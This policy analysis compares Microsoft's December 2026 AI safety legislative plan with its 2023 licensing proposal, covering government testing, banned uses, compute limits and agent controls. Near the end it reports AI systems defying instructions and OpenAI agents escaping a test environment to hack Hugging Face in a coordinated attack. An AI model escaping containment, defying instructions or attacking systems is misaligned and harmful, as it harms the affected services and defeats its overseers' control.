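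Negotiators agreed on the changes to the AI Act on 7 May 2026 and moved most duties for high-risk systems to 2027, according to AI CERTs. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Microsoft's recent revenue of roughly $90 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

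Microsoft isn't known to have commented publicly on these powers since they took effect. In September 2023, it welcomed the Parliament's plan for an AI Office to handle especially serious cases. It asked that in other cases a company answer to a single national regulator, in the country of its main European establishment.

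## Whether the December 2026 plan restores the 2023 proposal

Microsoft gradually returned to asking for binding rules during 2026. Around May, Smith discussed Anthropic's Mythos model on his podcast, Tools and Weapons, with Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister and an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In the episode, *AI's Mythos Moment*, Smith described the idea behind the AI summit Sunak had hosted in 2023. Governments would learn to evaluate models, companies would submit models before release, and there would be "some mechanism" for managing the risks.

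Smith also recalled that Vice President JD Vance had warned in early 2025 that regulation would slow innovation. That "doesn't look quite the same today after Mythos", he said. Smith himself had told Senator Cruz in May 2025 that preapproval requirements would slow innovation. But "some mechanism" could mean a voluntary one, like the testing agreements Microsoft made with the American and British governments that May.

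In June the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing cybersecurity. Officials then pressed OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which at first was available only to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, according to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*. Smith thought the government was right to act on its concern about Fable but had used the wrong tool. When he complained that month of regulation without transparent rules, he was objecting to the government's method, not its power to intervene.

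On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

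Satya Nadella attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that the text was one page long and set no penalties or timeline. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had come up with the idea the week before. Microsoft may have thought the accord too weak, or disliked signing a text that a competitor had drafted in a hurry. It probably didn't object to the aims, since Smith praised the accord in December.

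In October, Smith himself said that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines, and he called for global regulation with an emergency brake for developers (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). He also wanted mandatory incident reports (Sunil, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*). The next day he urged industry and governments to "act with urgency" (AFP, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards*). The request for incident reports was fairly modest because California already required them, and he asked for much more in December.

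### What Microsoft asked for

On 8 December Smith published a blog post with five steps for federal lawmakers, and Microsoft released *AI Safety Can't Wait*, the policy paper behind it. As Giella listed them, the steps were to:

1. put legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities;
2. regulate the safety of advanced frontier models, including through government evaluations;
3. prevent misuse, partly by requiring cloud providers to know which customers are accessing AI models;
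4. prepare society for AI incidents;
5. strengthen international cooperation.

Smith wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027.

The second step is the closest to a licence. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. It argues that these models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Developers would still test their own models, and independent assessors would also examine them.

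Giella and Constantin both reported that the government would be able to block a model it considered too dangerous. Microsoft is less direct in the paper's executive summary. It says test results should inform decisions about "what may proceed", which implies that some models may not. It also wants legislators to create powers in advance for capabilities that become too consequential to leave to private companies. Officials would start by requiring more information, testing, safeguards, monitoring or conditions on deployment. If those weren't enough, they could restrict a company's access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control.

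These last powers go beyond the 2023 proposal. A government that restricts computing power can slow a company's whole research programme, while refusing a licence keeps only one model off the market.

### The two uses closed to companies

Smith wanted to bar private companies from two uses of AI: applications designed to break encryption, and autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems without meaningful human oversight. In 2023 he hadn't taken up Woodrow Hartzog's call for outright bans on some uses of AI. Now he was proposing bans himself, though on different uses.

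His reason for the first ban was that "without reliable encryption, every aspect of our societies would be put at risk", as quoted in CNA's *Microsoft sounds alarm on AI risks, urges self-improvement limits* (2026). Banks, hospitals and governments all depend on encryption. But the ban would cover only applications "designed" to break it, and a general-purpose model might be very good at breaking encryption although nobody designed it for that. The ban might also apply to researchers who attack encryption methods to find their weaknesses before criminals do. Congress would have to exempt that work or move it into government.

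The second ban has a similar problem. Constantin reported that Smith wanted to prohibit autonomous self-improvement "with unlimited compute". No company has unlimited compute, so the ban, taken literally, would never apply. Smith presumably meant that the law should set a limit. He separately asked lawmakers to consider capping the compute that private companies use at the absolute frontier.

A fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improve, a problem Microsoft raised in 2023 when it criticised compute thresholds. If the compute needed for the same work fell by three quarters each year, then after two years a company under the cap could do research that had once needed sixteen times as much compute.

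"Meaningful human oversight" also needs a definition. A researcher who designs an experiment and asks an AI agent to run it is clearly in charge, but one who approves two hundred agent-designed experiments a day may exercise little real oversight. To address this, Microsoft asks for "graduated boundaries", which would let human-directed research continue and tighten safeguards as the AI's autonomy and capability increased. This is more workable than a single boundary, but someone still has to decide where each one lies.

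It is also unclear how firmly Microsoft supports these bans. In his post, quoted by Giella, Smith called it "imperative" for governments to put dangerous capabilities off limits. In the executive summary of its paper, Microsoft asks for an "evidence-based conversation about whether" to do so. Microsoft could have that conversation without accepting a ban. But in a section heading of the same paper, Microsoft calls for legal limits on both developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, so the softer wording may just be careful drafting.

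### The 2023 checklist again

| 2023 demand | December 2026 plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | No request for a licence; compulsory government tests and a power to block a release | Replaced |
| New regulator | No request for a new agency; more money and expertise for government testing | Weaker |
| Notice of training runs | No general duty to give notice; providers identify who obtains frontier-scale compute | Weaker |
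| Risk assessments | Evaluation by the developer and by independent assessors | Kept |
| Testing before release | The same, plus compulsory government testing at the frontier | Stricter |
| Deployment controls and monitoring | Conditions and monitoring, limits on what AI agents may do, and safety brakes | Stricter |
| Licensed data centres, customer checks | No request for data-centre licences; more detailed customer checks | Partly kept |
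| International cooperation | Comparable tests, common customer checks and joint preparation for incidents | Kept, in more detail |
| *Not on the checklist:* banned uses | Breaking encryption and unsupervised self-improvement | New |
| *Not on the checklist:* limits on compute | Possible restrictions on private companies | New |

The entries on licences and the regulator are based on Smith's five steps and the paper's executive summary, where Microsoft asks for neither a licence nor a new agency. It does want governments to invest in the institutions that test models. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which already evaluates them. But CAISI is part of NIST, which can't keep a model off the market, so Congress would have to give that power to CAISI or another body. In that sense the plan needs a regulator, even though Microsoft doesn't ask for a new one.

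Compulsory testing amounts to a licence if a developer must delay release when officials don't finish testing its model in time. The phrase "required before release" leaves this unclear. If the developer must wait, the plan is very close to Microsoft's 2023 proposal and is also the kind of preapproval requirement that Smith warned senators against in May 2025.

The data-centre row matters more to Microsoft's business. The 2023 licence would have required its cloud to meet federal standards for physical security and cybersecurity. The 2026 plan keeps only the customer checks, though Microsoft now describes them more fully. A provider would have to find out who ultimately controls an account, which would make it harder for a banned developer to rent chips through a front company. It would also have to watch for signs that a customer had been hacked, was evading the rules or was seriously misusing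 its access. Microsoft wants countries to agree on common minimum checks, so that a customer turned away in one country can't sign up in another.

In 2023 Microsoft proposed safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure. It now wants a brake for any "high-consequence" system. The brake would be under outside control and able to pause, isolate or shut down unauthorised activity. Each AI agent would also have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires, and controls outside the model would enforce those limits. For example, an agent that a company uses to sort invoices shouldn't be able to log in to the payroll system, even if the model generates a persuasive reason for doing so.

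### How narrow the "true frontier" is

In 2023 Smith couldn't say whether a licence should apply only to the most powerful models of the moment or to every model above a fixed level. Microsoft now seems to have chosen the first option, since it wants governments to test models it calls "frontier-defining".

A moving threshold keeps the number of tests small, but it can miss dangerous models. For example, officials might test the first model able to break into bank networks, because it is at the frontier, and limit access to a few security firms. A year later, a second company might build a model with the same ability. If other models are more capable by then, the second model would not define the frontier and might not need a government test. Its ability to break into banks would be no less dangerous, and its developer may be less careful than the first.

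Microsoft expects new AI abilities to spread, so it wants governments and industry to use the time before they do to strengthen the systems at risk, by fixing software flaws faster and giving defenders better AI tools. In the example, the banks would have a year to repair their networks. This could work well for software. It is less promising for biological weapons, because nobody can patch people against a new virus the way a bank patches a server. For those weapons, Microsoft relies partly on better screening of customers and the genetic sequences they order.

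A narrow threshold also suits Microsoft as a developer. If the government tested only the two or three most capable general models, it would probably test OpenAI's and Anthropic's before Microsoft's MAI models. But a test of OpenAI's models can cost Microsoft money, because the company sells them.

### One model under both regimes

A hypothetical developer wants to build the most capable model in the world and plans to let AI agents design and run most of the experiments. Halfway through training, its staff discover that the model can break into hospital computers without human help.

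Under the 2023 proposal, the developer would have told a regulator about the training run in advance and might have needed a licence to begin, though Smith told senators in September 2023 that notice would mostly be enough. The developer would have reported the hacking ability on finding it. The regulator could then have refused a licence to release the model for not meeting safety and security objectives, which Microsoft left governments to define. If the regulator had been slow, the developer would have had to wait.

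Under the 2026 plan, the company renting out the chips would check the developer's identity, but the developer wouldn't have a general duty to announce the run. The government could first step in if agents were doing the developer's research without meaningful human oversight. Officials could then require more safeguards or limit the computing power. They could do this before anyone knew what the model could do, which is earlier than a licence to deploy would have allowed.

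The discovery about hospitals might not reach the government immediately. Microsoft distinguishes compulsory reports of "defined critical incidents" from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. An alarming laboratory result seems closer to a warning sign than an incident, so the developer might be free to withhold it until the government tested the model. In 2023 Microsoft wanted regulators to hear about such abilities during training.

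Before release, government testers would examine the model and should find the hacking ability themselves. They might require better safeguards, restrict who could use the model or block it. They would base these decisions on safety and robustness standards that governments haven't written yet, so this part is about as vague as it was in 2023. Neither the executive summary nor the Blueprint sets a penalty for a developer that releases a model without a test.

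The plan covers some internal use better than a licence to deploy would. Its limits on self-improvement would apply to a developer that kept a model off the market and used it to build the next one. They wouldn't apply if the developer's staff used the model for something else, such as financial trading.

### Open-weight models

Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models from the compulsory testing to protect smaller developers, Constantin reported. The exemption partly answers the "conundrum" Smith described to senators in 2023, but it does not address the danger he had in mind, that someone might use a freely available model to create a virus.

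The exemption doesn't match its justification very well, because large companies can also publish their weights and small ones can keep their models private. Exempting developers below a certain revenue, as California does for some duties, would protect small companies more directly.

Testing before release also matters most for open-weight models. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its servers if officials discover a month after launch that it can help make a weapon. If they discover this about a model whose weights have been published, thousands of people may already have copies, and a power to halt the release is useless.

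Microsoft could reply that open-weight models usually trail the best private ones, so the government would already have tested something stronger and would know what to expect. That defence is reasonable while the gap lasts, but it would fail if a company released the weights of a frontier model. The law could limit the exemption to models behind the frontier, but a rule that tests only frontier models wouldn't cover those models anyway. The exemption therefore has an effect only for open-weight models at the frontier, where it is hardest to defend.

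### State law

The December 2026 plan names federal duties, but neither its five steps nor its executive summary mentions state AI laws. This is almost the reverse of Microsoft's position in June 2025, when Fred Humphries supported preempting state frontier laws and named no federal duties to replace them.

The plan could work without preemption. A developer could publish a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, have an auditor check it for Illinois, and submit its model to federal testers without breaking one law to obey another. But Microsoft may still want preemption. The Senate draft reported in September combined a federal override of state laws with a power to block unsafe models, so a company that supported such a bill would get preemption without having to ask for it. Microsoft's views on the terms of an override, and on whether states could add their own duties, would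 be better evidence of its position than its silence.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

*Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'* (Goldman, 2026) describes the plan as the "most urgent plea yet from a Big Tech company" to rein in AI. That is true only if Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for more, doesn't count as a Big Tech company.

Giella found that Dario Amodei and Smith both wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, human control, limits on recursive self-improvement and more real authority for governments. But Amodei also proposed a compulsory waiting period before certain deployments. He wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", which would let them see how a developer trains and uses its models as well as the finished product. In the hospital example, an evaluator inside the company might have learned about the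 hacking ability within days.

Microsoft and Anthropic differ most on how fast AI should advance. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models, while Mustafa Suleyman said that Microsoft's proposals would "enable responsible acceleration". The cap on compute that Smith raised would slow frontier development in practice, but he only asked lawmakers to consider it.

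OpenAI is warier than Anthropic of letting the government block a model, though according to Giella it has joined others in calling for compulsory self-reporting, capability thresholds, independent testing and incident reporting. In November Sam Altman suggested "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with sufficient safeguards in place before AI passes each threshold. A limit on intelligence itself would cover more than Smith's two banned uses, but it would be very hard to measure, and Altman acknowledged that interpreting such standards would take judgement.

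On the power to stop a release, Microsoft's position is closer to Anthropic's than to that of OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns. Simple self-interest does not easily explain this, because a blocked OpenAI model would cost Microsoft revenue, and Microsoft could have adopted OpenAI's more cautious position without attracting much attention.

Microsoft put more emphasis than either company on international cooperation. Smith again compared AI with aviation, where countries share safety standards, and he wanted the United States and China to work together at global summits. Microsoft proposed that governments make their tests comparable enough to accept one another's results, much as Smith had asked in 2023. The plan would also let countries with few experts rely on those with more.

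### Reactions to the plan

Anthropic welcomed the proposal and offered its support. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, wrote of a "broad consensus building in favor of mandatory testing", human oversight and bipartisan federal legislation. Tom Northrup, the founder of Human First AI, told Giella that laws for technology giants wouldn't protect an ordinary company unless someone there controlled what its AI could do. Microsoft's proposed limits on agents address part of that concern, but a business would still have to choose sensible permissions.

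Endicott (2026) made the harshest criticism, accusing Microsoft of double standards in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*. The charge has some merit, because Microsoft already shares models with CAISI and could promise today, without Congress, not to release a frontier model until CAISI had finished testing it and Microsoft had fixed any serious problems.

Smith would presumably answer that one company can't solve the problem alone. He wrote that the technology sector had "created a system that no one within it controls". A developer that waits three months for test results may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a law removes that disadvantage by making everyone wait. This is a good argument for a law, but a weaker excuse for Microsoft than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because Microsoft's own models compete largely on price and it would lose less by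 waiting.

Some members of Congress already wanted what Smith was asking for. The Senate draft with a power to block unsafe models had been under negotiation since September. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, was preparing an AI safety bill with a "kill switch", as Broadband Breakfast noted beside Associated Press' *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026). Lieu's bill is hard to reconcile with Smith's complaint to the Financial Times, reported by Constantin, that lawmakers seemed resigned to an AI "catastrophe", though the bill wasn't a response to Microsoft and doesn't show that Lieu supports its plan.

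These drafts also make the plan easier to judge than the Blueprint was. When Microsoft proposed a licence in 2023, Congress had only a five-paragraph outline. With the 2026 drafts, Microsoft can say which provisions it supports, and the amendments its lobbyists request will show how much of the plan it is willing to defend.

### Why Microsoft changed its position

Smith cited the events of 2026 as the reason. He wrote that AI systems had defied instructions and that AI-enabled cyberattacks had taken down services. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages as they coordinated the attack.

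In 2023 Microsoft defended its safety brakes by pointing out that testers had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to evade human oversight. That reassurance was out of date by December 2026. The new plan places both the brakes and the limits on agents outside the model, where they would be harder for an agent to tamper with, so the incidents seem to have influenced what Microsoft asked for.

They don't fully explain the timing. Smith was already talking about pre-release evaluation around May, and he complained about the lack of rules in July, a month before the Hugging Face case attracted wide attention. Mythos had clearly affected his thinking by then, and the government's response to the new models probably had too.

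In 2025 officials were not halting model releases, and a law would have given them the power to do so. By the summer of 2026 they were pulling and delaying models without such a law, and the delay to GPT-5.6 affected a product that Microsoft sells. A statute could now protect companies as well as restrict them, by setting the grounds officials needed and the time they could take. In December Smith applauded the administration for intervening "informally" to delay releases and insist on more testing, and asked Congress to put testing under the rule of law. For a company that expected the interventions to continue, accepting a legal power to block models was a smaller concession than it would have been a year earlier.

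Public alarm made a law look more achievable. In early September, three months before the plan, dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI safety, according to Thompson. If Microsoft had only been waiting for better political conditions, it could have published its proposal then, though a paper of nearly 60 pages takes some time to write.

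The influence of Microsoft's rivals is harder to separate from the other factors. The Associated Press said Smith was joining a growing number of voices for stronger regulation, and Altman had made his proposal the month before. The rivals' statements explain why it was fairly safe for Microsoft to ask for a power to block releases, but probably not why it wanted one, since OpenAI was wary of the idea. A company that calls alone for strict rules risks annoying its partners and the White House, but by December Anthropic was asking for stricter ones and the president had signed a safety accord with six of Microsoft's competitors and suppliers.
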